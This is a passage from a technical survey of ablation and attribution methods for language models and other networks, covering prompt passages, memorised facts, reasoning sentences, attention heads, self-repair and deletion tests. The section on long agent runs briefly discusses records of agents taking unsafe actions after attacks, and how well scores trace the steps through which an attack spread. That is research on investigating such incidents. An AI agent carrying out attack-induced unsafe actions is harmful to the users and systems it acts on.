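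The last option, conditional removal, is to average over everything that could have stood in the gap. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) does this with the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't need a second model to suggest replacements. A language model predicts only forwards, but the words that fit a gap also depend on the text after it. The method therefore uses Bayes' rule to weight each candidate word in proportion to its probability given the text before the gap, multiplied by the probability of the rest of the prompt if that word is in the gap.

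Take the prompt "The capital of France is" with the response "Paris", and suppose that only four words could replace "France".

| Word in the gap | Probability after "The capital of" | Probability that "is" follows | Weight | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | – |
| France | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Italy | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Spain | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

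The average probability of "Paris" is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.455, so the score of "France" is log(0.90/0.455) = 0.68.

The average includes the original word, so it can't fall below that word's weight times the original probability. This limits the score to at most log(1/weight), which is log 2 = 0.69 for "France". A word that the rest of the prompt makes 95% certain can score at most 0.05, however much the response depends on it. In the experiments, tokens with scores near zero mostly had few plausible alternatives, which is consistent with this limit. Shilpika and colleagues tested eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters on seven short prompts. Longer prompts would be a problem because the exact calculation requires testing every token in the vocabulary, and even an older model like GPT-2 has about 50,000.

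### The same answer in other words

All these versions measure the probability of one exact wording. Suppose one passage says that the bridge "was opened to traffic in 1932", another says that it "dates from 1932", and the model answers "It was opened to traffic in 1932". Without the first passage, the model would probably write "It dates from 1932". If the probability of the original sentence falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the first passage scores log 10 = 2.3, even though the model would still give the right year. The score correctly measures the passage's effect on the wording but exaggerates how much the fact depends on it.

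An alternative is to let the model write a new response and check whether the response still makes the same claim. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei et al., 2026) compared the two approaches on short biographies that models had written from lists of facts. For each sentence, a method selected the facts it attributed the sentence to. The researchers measured how well the sentence survived with only these facts in the prompt and subtracted how well it survived without them, so a larger difference means a better selection.

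One method, word matching, picked facts whose wording resembled the sentence. For Llama-3.1-8B, its gap was 0.725 when Rezaee and colleagues measured the probability of the original sentence. For the same facts, the gap was only 0.060 when the model wrote a new biography and a second model judged whether it still implied the sentence. They attribute word matching's advantage on the first measure to verbatim phrasing. Removing one fact at a time had a gap of 0.123 on the second measure, about twice that of word matching.

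Part of the contrast may come from the judge, which had to choose between "implies" and "contradicts". A new biography that omits the fact does neither, so it can get a middling score, which shrinks the gap. Generating new responses also takes more computation than scoring an old one, and the result varies between attempts. But this method works for models whose token probabilities aren't available.

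### Why a passage that gives the answer can score near zero

The following table shows the probability of "1932" in four situations, along with the scores.

| Situation | All passages | Without A | Without A and B | Score of A | Score of A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A gives the year | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| A and B both give it | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3.89 |
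| A gives it and the model already knows it | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Only a third passage gives it | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, B also scores 0.02, so both passages look useless, but removing both makes the answer 49 times less likely. This is the negative interaction of redundant features again, and the remedy is again to remove them together. Ten passages form only 45 pairs, but when three or four passages contain the same fact, larger groups have to be removed. Grouping the passages containing the same fact first, then removing each group as a whole, is more practical.

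That doesn't help in the third row. Removing text from the prompt does not remove the fact from the model's weights, so no combination of passages gets a high score. The scores are correct, because the model would give the same answer without the passages. But we can't tell from them whether the model took the year from A or from memory. Passage A on its own scores almost the same as an irrelevant passage.

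### Getting by with fewer runs

Testing a short prompt passage by passage is quick, but testing a long report this way is slow because it may contain a thousand sentences. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines three ways to approximate the attribution scores with less computation.

The first way to reduce computation is to reuse earlier results. In most language models, the computation for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so removing the seventh passage leaves the results for the first six unchanged. A program can store those results and recompute only what follows. If the passages are of equal length, this halves the computation on average.

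The second is to search from large to small. If the thousand sentences form 50 paragraphs of 20, the researcher can ablate each paragraph, pick the two with the highest scores and then ablate their 40 sentences. That takes 90 ablations instead of 1,000. However, a paragraph whose content also appears elsewhere may score near zero, so the researcher would never ablate its sentences.

The third is to compute the scores on a smaller model and assume that the large one depends on the same passages.

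ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) instead removes random combinations of passages. It is a version of LIME that gives each passage one weight and takes the likelihood of the original response as the output. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, since usually only a few passages matter. When that is true, the method can need far fewer runs than there are passages.

Random combinations also help with duplicates. In the second row of the table, B is missing from half of the random prompts, and in those prompts A makes a large difference. A linear fit to the log-probabilities, without the penalty, would give A and B a weight of 1.95 each instead of 0.02. But the benefit shrinks as copies are added. With five copies of the fact, only one prompt in 16 lacks all four of a given copy's duplicates, and each copy's weight drops to roughly 0.25.

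SPEX identifies interactions between passages. It assumes that only a few sets of passages have a large joint effect, removes passages in patterns borrowed from error-correcting codes, and uses the outputs to find those sets. ProxySPEX, a later version, uses the observation that a large set with a strong interaction usually contains smaller sets that interact too. It fits decision trees to the outputs of random ablations and extracts the interactions from the trees, which takes fewer runs of the language model. For the two passages about the bridge, an exact description would be +3.87 for each passage alone and −3.85 for the pair, which shows that they are redundant.

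### Estimating all the scores at once

These shortcuts work well in practice but don't guarantee how accurate the scores are. In November 2026, Liaw and colleagues, at Google Research and Yale, published a method that gives such a guarantee under an assumption about the model.

We can give each token a weight wᵢ from 0 (present) to 1 (removed). At weights in between, the attention layers count the token only partly. The output is then a smooth function φ(w), which we can expand as a Taylor series around the full prompt. One backward pass gives the linear terms for all tokens, but the higher-order terms are harder to compute because there are nʳ coefficients of degree r for n tokens.

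The assumption, called stability, is that these parts shrink quickly. Let T⁽ʳ⁾ be the coefficients of degree r and ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ the square root of the sum of their squares. Then φ is stable if, for every B > 0 and every degree r ≥ 1,

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B)/Bʳ,

where α(B) doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. Taking B = 4, for example, the limit falls to a quarter with each further degree, so the first few degrees are enough. The method, which the researchers call sketching, then proceeds as follows.

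1. Compute the gradient of φ at the full prompt, which is the linear part.
2. Pick a random direction in the space of weights and compute how the gradient changes along it, up to some degree. This gives a noisy estimate of the higher parts for all tokens at once.
3. Repeat this with other random directions, discard the most extreme estimates and average the rest.
4. Find the tokens whose estimates are noisiest, remove each of them in turn and run the model.

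Stability limits the total noise over all tokens, so only a few can have very noisy estimates, and the last step stays short. Liaw and colleagues prove that, with a probability of 99%, every estimate is within a constant times ε of the true value after a number of evaluations on the order of

√(log(1/ε)) / ε,

or n, if that is smaller. The number of tokens doesn't appear in the formula, so a prompt ten times as long doesn't need more evaluations for the same accuracy. Higher accuracy does. Going from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.01 takes about 14 times as many.

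They also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor. The proof uses functions of the form φ(w) = wᵀAw, where A is a symmetric matrix. Removing token i alone gives the output Aᵢᵢ, so estimating all the scores means estimating the diagonal of A. Each evaluation gives only the product of A with one or two vectors, and estimating the whole diagonal accurately takes many such products.

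The formula omits constant factors, and each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary run because it computes derivatives of several degrees. The experiment is very small. Llama-3.2-1B answered a question about a heat-sensitive coating from a prompt with 12 passages, one of which contained the answer. The researchers scored that passage exactly and used the sketches for the other 11. The coefficients shrank over the four degrees they measured, as stability requires. They say that with 12 passages, removing each one may be faster. It remains to be tested whether long prompts are stable and at what length the method starts to save time.

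Even perfect estimates would leave the bridge passages at 0.02 each, since the method estimates the ordinary ablation score and not the interactions.

### From the passages or from memory?

Citations should tell readers where a claim came from, so it matters whether ablation can detect claims that the model made from memory. Testing this requires knowing the true source of a claim, and one way to find it is to change the fact in the passage. For example, if researchers change a date in the passage from 1932 to 1957, an answer of 1957 comes from the passage and an answer of 1932 comes from the model's memory.

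Abbas, Zia and Windridge (*Cited but Unused*, 2026) did this with dates and other numbers, replacing each one throughout the passages and their titles. In six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory. Citations did not help identify these claims. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of them had a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

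They then tested whether ablation scores could separate the two kinds of claim. Removing a passage should have little effect on a claim the model made from memory, so these claims should have lower scores. They measured the separation by AUROC, the probability that a random claim from memory scores lower than a random claim from the passages. For example, if two claims from memory score 0.1 and 0.6, and three claims from the passages score 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, there are six pairs. Only one is in the wrong order (0.6 and 0.4), so the AUROC is 5/6 = 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

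Removing one passage at a time and taking the largest score among the passages gave an AUROC of 0.541 to 0.667, depending on the model. Removing all the passages together was somewhat better, at 0.619 to 0.751. ContextCite was tested on one model with 64 random ablations per claim and reached 0.507, no better than guessing. Removing one passage at a time reached 0.541 on the same model.

Abbas and colleagues think this is because removing a passage takes support away from every possible answer at once and doesn't force the model to choose between them. If another passage or the model's memory supplies the same value, the probability of that value barely falls, whichever source the model used. The test result is a good reason not to treat a low score as proof that a claim came from memory. However, the test doesn't measure how often ablation picks the right passage among several, and these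 methods weren't designed to detect memory.

The best signals, with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared the model's predictions with and without the passages at only the token that carried the disputed value. Even these signals mostly detect whether the model can produce the value without the passages, rather than whether it used the passages in its answer. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, could produce 220 of the values without any passages, but in 191 of these cases it still followed the altered passage.

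Larger models within one family also relied on memory more often, from 1.2% of claims in the smallest to 13.3% in the largest. Scores computed on a small model may therefore not explain a large one, because the small model may depend on a passage that the large one doesn't.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (July 2026), Trinh, Zhu and Szyller directly controlled what three models had learned by training them further on a set of cybersecurity documents. They compared the scores before and after this training. Each of their 1,987 questions came with six passages, three from the training documents and three from documents the models had never been trained on.

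After the training, scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and a third method based on the response's probability tended to be lower. Scores from a fourth method, TokenShapley, changed only slightly because it uses the model's internal representations instead. The rankings changed a lot. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a scale where identical rankings score 1 and the top places count most. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.3. The training may have changed the models in other ways too, so new knowledge may not explain the whole shift.

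Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to identify passages the model had already learned. Their best result was 52% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

They consider the scores unfaithful because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its importance when the model learns the same fact. That requirement is reasonable for a tool that selects evidence for readers, who may want the supporting passage whether or not the model needed it. It is wrong for ablation, which measures how much the model's output changes when the passage is removed. If the model has learned the fact, removing the passage changes the output less, so the score should fall.

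### Long runs of an agent

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, reading files, calling tools and sending messages. Each step adds to its prompt, so researchers can ask which earlier step led to a given action. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) provides 1,351 records of agents' steps. In each record, annotators assisted by language models marked the main cause of one action. These actions include completed tasks, unsafe actions and refusals.

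Removing one step at a time ranked the marked cause first in 53.7% of cases. This rate varied greatly with the distance between the cause and the action.

| Action to explain | Cause is the step directly before | Cause is two or more steps back |
|---|---|---|
| Completed task | 100% | 12% |
| Unsafe action | 85% | 37% |
| Refusal | 95% | 45% |
| All | 92% | 30% |

The perfect score in the first row isn't impressive, since those prompts contained only the system's instructions and the user's request. Some records also have more than one plausible cause, so part of the error may come from the annotations.

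Redundancy probably explains much of the drop. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice. The agent writes down that it will pay the invoice, opens the file and makes the payment. Removing the user's request changes little, because the agent's plan repeats it. The request caused the plan, but the score doesn't count that effect because the plan stays in the prompt when the request is removed.

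For unsafe actions, the annotators also marked intermediate steps. The three highest-scored steps included 64% to 90% of the steps that carried out the action, depending on the source of the records, but only 21% to 29% of the earlier steps through which the attack spread. Someone investigating an attack with these scores would therefore learn more about how it ended than how it spread.

The researchers also tried revealing the steps in the order they happened and crediting each one with the resulting change in the action's log-probability. This corresponds to the row of a Shapley table in which the steps are added chronologically, so the first step to supply a piece of information gets the credit. For completed tasks, this method ranked the marked cause first in 62% of cases, compared with 37% for removing one step at a time. For refusals, it did so in only 15% of cases, compared with 70%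 for removal.

### Sentences of the model's own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the same problem arises in this reasoning. Deleting a sentence leaves the later ones in place, including those the model wrote only because of it. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) replace the sentence and let the model rewrite everything after it.

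1. Cut the reasoning off just before the sentence.
2. Let the model continue from there to a final answer, 100 times.
3. Keep the continuations whose first sentence means something different from the original.
4. Compare their final answers with those from continuations that start with the original sentence.

Suppose a model makes a mistake, writes "Let me check this with smaller numbers", then finds and corrects the mistake. Deleting the sentence about checking barely changes the probability of the final answer, because the correction is still in the text. But if 90% of continuations generated after the sentence reach the right answer, and only 50% of those generated after a different sentence do, the sentence raised the chance of success by 40 percentage points.

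Deleting a sentence can also have a large effect when replacing it has little. Deleting "So 17 × 24 = 408" may make the next lines much less likely, because they use 408 without any earlier line that derives it. If the model writes a replacement sentence and continues from there, it can do the multiplication a sentence later and reach the same answer, so the original sentence has little effect.

In the experiments, the sentences with the largest effects were typically those where the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. Deleting a plan may have little effect even when the plan matters, because the steps that follow it also reveal what it was.

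The method needs far more computation than deletion. At 100 continuations per sentence, reasoning with 150 sentences requires 15,000 continuations, each of which runs to a final answer. The method also works poorly for sentences that the model almost always writes at that point, because hardly any of the 100 continuations begin with a different sentence.

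## Ablating components inside a network

Ablating a part of a network changes the inputs to all the later parts, much as replacing a sentence of a model's reasoning changes everything the model writes after it. These parts range from single neurons to whole layers. A neuron computes a single number from a weighted sum of its inputs. An attention head moves information from one word to another. A layer contains a set of attention heads followed by an MLP block, which holds thousands of neurons and processes each word separately.

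In a transformer, all these components work on a shared list of numbers for each word, called the residual stream. Each head or MLP block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it. A component's output is therefore an input to the rest of the network, and the definition of the ablation score carries over. Let a(x) be the component's output on the input x, also called its activation, and let f(x; a := r) be the model's output when a researcher overwrites that activation with r. The score is

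f(x) − f(x; a := r).

Unlike ablating a pixel, which leaves the other pixels unchanged, ablating a component can change the output of every component after it.

### Four replacement values

Researchers mostly choose r in one of four ways.

- Zero ablation: r = 0.
- Mean ablation: r = ā, the average of a(x′) over a reference set of inputs x′.
- Resample ablation: r = a(x′) for an input x′ drawn at random from the reference set, often averaged over several draws.
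- Optimal ablation: r = the constant c that minimises E[loss(f(x; a := c))], the model's average error over a dataset.

It helps to write the activation as its reference mean plus a deviation specific to this input:

a(x) = ā + d(x).

Zero ablation removes both the constant part and the deviation d(x). Mean ablation removes only d(x), and resample ablation replaces d(x) with the deviation d(x′) of another input. Optimal ablation also removes d(x), but sets the constant part to the value that harms the network's performance least.

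Suppose a head outputs a single number, rather than the long list a real head outputs, with a mean of 5 and a current value of 6. Mean ablation changes the output by 1. Zero ablation changes it by 6, but 5 of that is the mean, which doesn't depend on the current input. If the rest of the network just adds the head's output to the final result, the head's scores under the two methods are also 1 and 6.

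Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, point out that zero is an arbitrary value for a component, with no reason to expect it to be neutral. Image pixels are often rescaled to have a mean of zero, but a head's output is not. If a head's output stayed near 5 while the later layers learned their weights, a zero can be far outside anything those layers have processed.

For example, suppose the head's output a is 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half, the later layers compute |a − 5|, and the correct answer is always 1.

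| Replacement | Value of a | Model's output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 | |
| Zero | 0 | 5 | −4 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Resample | 4 or 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Optimal | 4 or 6 | 1 | 0 |

Under zero ablation, the head seems to lower the output. Under mean ablation, it seems to raise the output, although the value 5 never occurs in the intact model either. Optimal ablation shows that a constant 6 would work as well as the head.

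### Which question each value answers

Zero ablation measures the effect of deleting the component, so it is the right test for shrinking a network. Mean ablation measures how much the output depends on what the component computed for this particular input. Resample ablation measures how much it matters that the component processed this input rather than another. Optimal ablation replaces the component's output with the best possible constant, so it measures the performance the model must lose when the component can't transmit any information about the input.

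For mean and resample ablation, the reference set determines which information is removed. In the earlier example, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence about Mary and John at the store with the right name. If the reference set consists of the same sentence with other names, the mean activation still contains everything these sentences have in common, including the fact that a name comes next, so mean ablation removes only the information about which name it is. If the reference set consists of random web pages, mean ablation also removes the information that a name comes next. A head that only signals that a name comes next would therefore score about zero with the first reference set but could score highly with the second.

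Resample ablation also tends to change the activation more than mean ablation does. An activation with standard deviation σ is typically σ away from its mean, but √2 × σ away from a second, independent draw. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) found that resample ablation did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of an image classifier's twelve blocks, and significantly less in none.

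### Self-repair

GPT-2 small has three heads, called name movers, that copy the right name to the output in sentences like the one about the store. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that ablating all three does not ruin the answer.

1. In the intact model, the logit of the right name is 2.57 higher than that of the wrong one. Eight other heads, the backups, directly contribute 0.57 to this margin.
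2. Zero ablation of the name movers removes their contribution from the residual stream.
3. Later components compute their outputs from the altered stream, and the direct contribution of the backups rises to 1.68.
4. The margin ends up at 2.29, so the three name movers have a joint score of only 0.28.

Researchers call this self-repair. One can measure the effect of the backups' response by ablating the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs. This lowers the margin by a further 0.57, so without the response the name movers would have scored about 0.85, three times as much.

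Self-repair is a form of redundancy. Suppose head A outputs 1, a later head B outputs 1 minus whatever A outputs, and the model adds the two. The intact output is 1 + 0 = 1. Removing A makes B output 1, so the total is still 1. Removing only B also leaves 1, and removing both leaves 0. Each head therefore scores 0, the pair scores 1, and their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, as in the redundant network with two inputs. A reader can see when two passages in a prompt contain the same fact, but B outputs 0 while A is present, so its activity in the intact model doesn't show that it is a backup.

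*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) dates the first reports of self-repair to 2023. Kevin Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while working out how GPT-2 small predicts the name. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a larger language model, compensated for one another, and called this the Hydra effect. In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda attributed part of self-repair to a few late neurons that oppose an earlier head, but do so less when that head is ablated. They attributed another part to normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. If ablation shrinks that size from 10 to 8, every remaining contribution grows by a quarter. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

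Normalisation isn't the main cause in the name-mover example. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* kept the divisors at their original values, the backups' ablation effects still grew about 80% as much.

### Is anything being repaired?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that many apparent backups are always active and counteract another component, rather than switching on when it fails, as the word "repair" suggests. Suppose one component adds 2 to the output and a later one always subtracts half of what the first adds, so the output is 1. Ablating the first component removes both the 2 and the −1, so the output falls by 1 instead of 2. The network seems to have repaired half of the damage, but the later component has followed the same rule throughout.

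An ordinary ablation can't distinguish between these explanations because it tests only one replacement value. Ahmad and colleagues therefore vary the activation gradually. They pair each prompt x with a partner x′ that has the opposite answer, take the midpoint m of the two activations and their difference Δ = a(x′) − a(x), and define the dose of any replacement value r as

λ(r) = 2(m − r)/Δ.

The original activation has a dose of +1, the midpoint 0 and the partner's activation −1. For the head with an output of 6 on this prompt and 4 on its partner, m = 5 and Δ = −2, so λ(r) = r − 5. Mean ablation has a dose of 0. Resample ablation inserts 4 or 6 at random, giving a dose of −1, which reverses the signal, or +1, which changes nothing. Zero ablation has a dose of −5, five times that of a full reversal.

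The same replacement can also produce a different dose for each prompt. If the head's outputs on another pair are 6.1 and 5.9, replacing the first with the overall mean of 5 gives a dose of 2 × (6 − 5)/(−0.2) = −10. In the experiments, mean ablation doses reached 5.1 in absolute value.

Ahmad and colleagues tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether statements are true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect of the statement on the verdict. The researchers varied the dose on these core neurons and measured the contribution of 81 later units, most of them single neurons. A unit's contribution is how far the margin between the right and the wrong verdict falls when the unit takes its value from the partner prompt. A unit that switches on after a failure should stay flat at first and then rise. A unit that responds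 in proportion should follow a straight line,

contribution = own + γ × λ,

where "own" is what the unit contributes at a dose of 0 and γ is the slope.

Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, which opposed the core neurons' signal, and positive for the other 16, which passed it on. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

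They then applied the method to the name movers in GPT-2 small. Of the ten later heads that the intervention could affect, seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a head already known to suppress whatever word the model is about to predict. The next steepest was −0.13.

This is good evidence that ablation often releases an opposition that was already there. The predictions at half doses show that the response is smooth, but a gentle curve might fit at least as well as a straight line. When the researchers refitted the GPT-2 lines without the intact model's data, two of the seven heads no longer passed the test, while a head that the intervention could barely affect passed it. The researchers also can't rule out units that do nothing in the intact model and switch on only after an ablation.

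The name-mover backups probably do more than offset the name movers. In the example with the 2 and the −1, ablating the second component after the first changes nothing, because half of zero is zero. But ablating the name movers and backups together, the eleven heads from the earlier example, had almost twice the sum of their separate effects, so the backups must supply part of the answer themselves. In the formula, a head can have both a positive "own" contribution and a negative slope.

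### Looking for backups after the failure

*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation score in the intact model. Its method therefore ablates each candidate twice.

1. Ablate the candidate in the intact model and measure the size of the change in the output.
2. Ablate the primary set, here the three name movers, and take the result as a new starting point.
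3. Ablate the candidate as well and measure the size of the change from there.
4. Subtract the first size from the second.

In the example with heads A and B, ablating B changes the output by 0 when A is intact and by 1 after A is ablated, so B scores 1. A head scores 0 if it is irrelevant or equally important in both situations. For a single output, the growth in the ablation score equals the negative of the sum of all interactions J(S) that involve the candidate and at least one member of the primary set, so one comparison captures them all. The actual method measures changes in the probabilities of all words, so it doesn't require anyone to specify the right answer. With 141 candidate heads, it takes 283 runs per prompt in addition to the intact run.

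The table shows how well two rankings of the heads in GPT-2 small identified the eight known backups. The numbers are AUROCs, here the probability that a known backup ranks above another head.

| Replacement | Ablating each head alone | Conditional co-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Resample | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Noise with the same mean and variance | 0.70 | 0.96 |

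The choice of replacement matters much less for conditional co-ablation than for ordinary ablation. The result also depends on removing the right heads first, since the AUROC fell to 0.40 when the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage.

The ranking is less impressive at the top, where only four of the first eight heads are known backups. Ablating the name movers with these eight heads gave a margin that differed by 0.99 from the margin after ablating them with the known backups. With random heads instead of these eight, the difference was 1.24. A much simpler method, ranking heads by how closely the size of their output follows that of the name movers in the intact model, did nearly as well on the table's measure, with an AUROC of 0.93. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof covers only measurements of each head by itself and because the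 real backups aren't fully dormant.

In twelve further tests covering several mechanisms, the scores correlated only weakly with how much repair each head did. The rank correlation averaged 0.12, though it was positive in eleven of the tests. The method also requires someone to supply the primary set, so it can only extend an existing explanation.

### What a large effect shows

A large ablation score shows that the model's output depends on the component under the chosen replacement, but not that the component computes the behaviour. For example, a head that outputs 5 on every input carries no information about the input, but zero ablation could ruin the model's performance on every task if later layers rely on that 5. Under mean ablation, the same head scores exactly zero because its mean output is also 5.

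In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) set the outputs of about five to ten heads to zero in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that had learned to reason step by step. Ablating heads linked to reasoning lowered the model's score on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, from 30.0% to 26.6%. Ablating heads linked to trivia questions lowered its scores on AIME 2024 and all three other tests to zero. Plausibly, the trivia heads supply something the model needs for any task, or the zeros disrupted everything after them, since it's unlikely that these heads do the mathematics themselves.

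In a 7-billion-parameter model of the same kind, ablating the reasoning heads raised the AIME score from 40.0% to 53.3%. AIME has only 30 problems, so the small model solved one fewer and the larger model solved four more. Neither change is strong evidence about what the heads do.

Researchers can check whether the damage is specific to the task. Li and Subramani did this for circuits, sets of components that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, logic, choosing the right name and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the largest effect, as estimated from gradients. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its examples.

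Most circuits passed the usual test, in which ablating a circuit's heads and MLP blocks should do more damage than ablating equally many random components of the same types. The difference averaged 56% of the model's original accuracy with the EAP-IG estimate and 11% with the RelP estimate.

But ablating another task's circuit often did nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the two ablations, in percentage points. A value near zero means the circuit isn't specific to its task.

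| Circuit consists of | Estimate | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks overlap a great deal across tasks. In one model, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Circuits of neurons are far more specific to each task, but they describe individual examples poorly. They typically contained only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a given example, while circuits of heads and MLP blocks contained 78% to 89% of the components that mattered.

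The mean-ablation column comes from a check on the main experiment, which replaced activations with zeros. For each task, the researchers instead replaced activations with their average over altered versions of the task's prompts, such as addition problems with other numbers. This removes information about the specific numbers but preserves the fact that the task is addition. The accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks and at least 0.80 for neurons, and the conclusions stayed the same.

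This is reassuring about large sets of components, but it may not hold for single heads, where the constant part of the activation can dominate the score. How the circuit was selected mattered more than the choice of replacement. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an overlap of only 0.23 (1 means identical), while the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks averaged 0.56.

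### Controls of the same size

Ablation can also do damage just because it changes the residual stream by a large amount at a sensitive place. Kousar and Zia designed a control for this. Mean ablation replaces a block's output a(x) with its mean ā, which is the same as adding the vector Δ = ā − a(x). (Δ here is not the difference between paired prompts.) The control keeps the original output and adds the entries of Δ to it in shuffled order. If Δ is (3, 0, −4), the control might add (0, −4, 3), which has the same length of 5. If the real ablation does no more damage than the control, the damage is not evidence that the block's content mattered.

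One experiment tested MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention with another kind of block called Mamba, on 50,000 photographs. In the smallest version, ablating one of the twelve blocks lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The control lowered it by only 0.016 points more. In DeiT-Small, a classifier that uses only attention, ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the control did, so the test can detect content where it matters.

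Shuffling can itself disrupt the network, because it moves large numbers into positions where the network normally has small ones. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, shuffling caused a 10.1-point drop, while the real ablation caused a drop of only 1.4 points. As a second control, Kousar and Zia kept every number in its place and flipped the signs of a random half. For MambaVision, this gave nearly the same result as shuffling.

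Another reason the difference in MambaVision is tiny is that ablating any single block does little damage. Kousar and Zia therefore measured the differences between real ablation and control relative to the damage. A score of 0 means that the control reproduces the damage of every block, and 1 means that the differences are as large as the damage. The smallest MambaVision scored 0.20, close to the 0.24 of Swin-T, another attention-only classifier, while DeiT-Small scored 0.91.

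### Why a small effect does not show irrelevance

Ablating MambaVision's blocks one at a time barely lowers its accuracy. But ablating all six attention blocks of the smallest version together lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, seven times the sum of their separate effects. As a control, shuffled changes of the same size to the same six blocks lowered accuracy by only 7.8 points, even when the shuffling preserved how the changes in different blocks lined up. The content of these blocks therefore matters a great deal, but the others can largely make up for the loss of any one of them. Ablating the six Mamba blocks together lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, compared with 1.8 for the control.

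Researchers can also miss a component's effect if they look only for what examples have in common. Li and Subramani repeated their experiment in one model using features, which are patterns of activity that a second network had learned to pick out. The model had to choose the right name in each sentence, and its accuracy stayed at 100% when they ablated the 256 features that recurred across sentences. When they ablated the features that mattered most for each sentence, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. These sets were several times larger, which may explain some of the difference. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between sentences.

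## Testing the scores and their dependence on settings

Explanation methods often disagree about which features matter. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings). Knowing each feature's true importance would settle such disagreements, but it is usually unknown. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out that if we knew what was important to the model, we wouldn't need to estimate it.

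Ablation scores are exact for single removals, but researchers need to test whether the scores also describe what the model relies on when several features change. They know the right answer for simple formulas and artificial data, but not for most trained networks.

### The deletion test

The usual substitute for an answer key is the deletion test, also called pixel flipping.

1. Rank the features by their scores.
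2. Run the model on the intact input and record the output.
3. Replace the highest-scored feature with a baseline value, run the model again and leave the feature replaced.
4. Continue down the ranking until every feature is gone.
5. Plot the outputs and compute the area under the curve, which is roughly the average of the recorded outputs.

With a good ranking, the output falls quickly and the area is small. The test can also remove the lowest-scored features first, in which case the output should stay high for a long time and the area should be large.

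Suppose a photograph of a dog is divided into three patches, two showing one ear each and one showing a collar, and a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. Covering one ear doesn't change the probability, but covering both lowers it by 0.6. Covering the collar lowers it by 0.2, regardless of which ears are covered.

| Order of removal | Intact | One removed | Two removed | All removed | Area (average) |
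|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collar, ear, ear | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| Ear, ear, collar | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Ear, collar, ear | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.65 |

The ablation scores are 0.2 for the collar and 0 for each ear, so the deletion test removes the collar first, and the area is 0.60. This equals the average over all possible orders, so the ablation ranking does no better than a random one. The Shapley values are 0.3 for each ear and 0.2 for the collar, which puts the ears first and lowers the area to 0.55. Because the deletion test removes features together, it exposes redundancy that the separate ablation scores miss.

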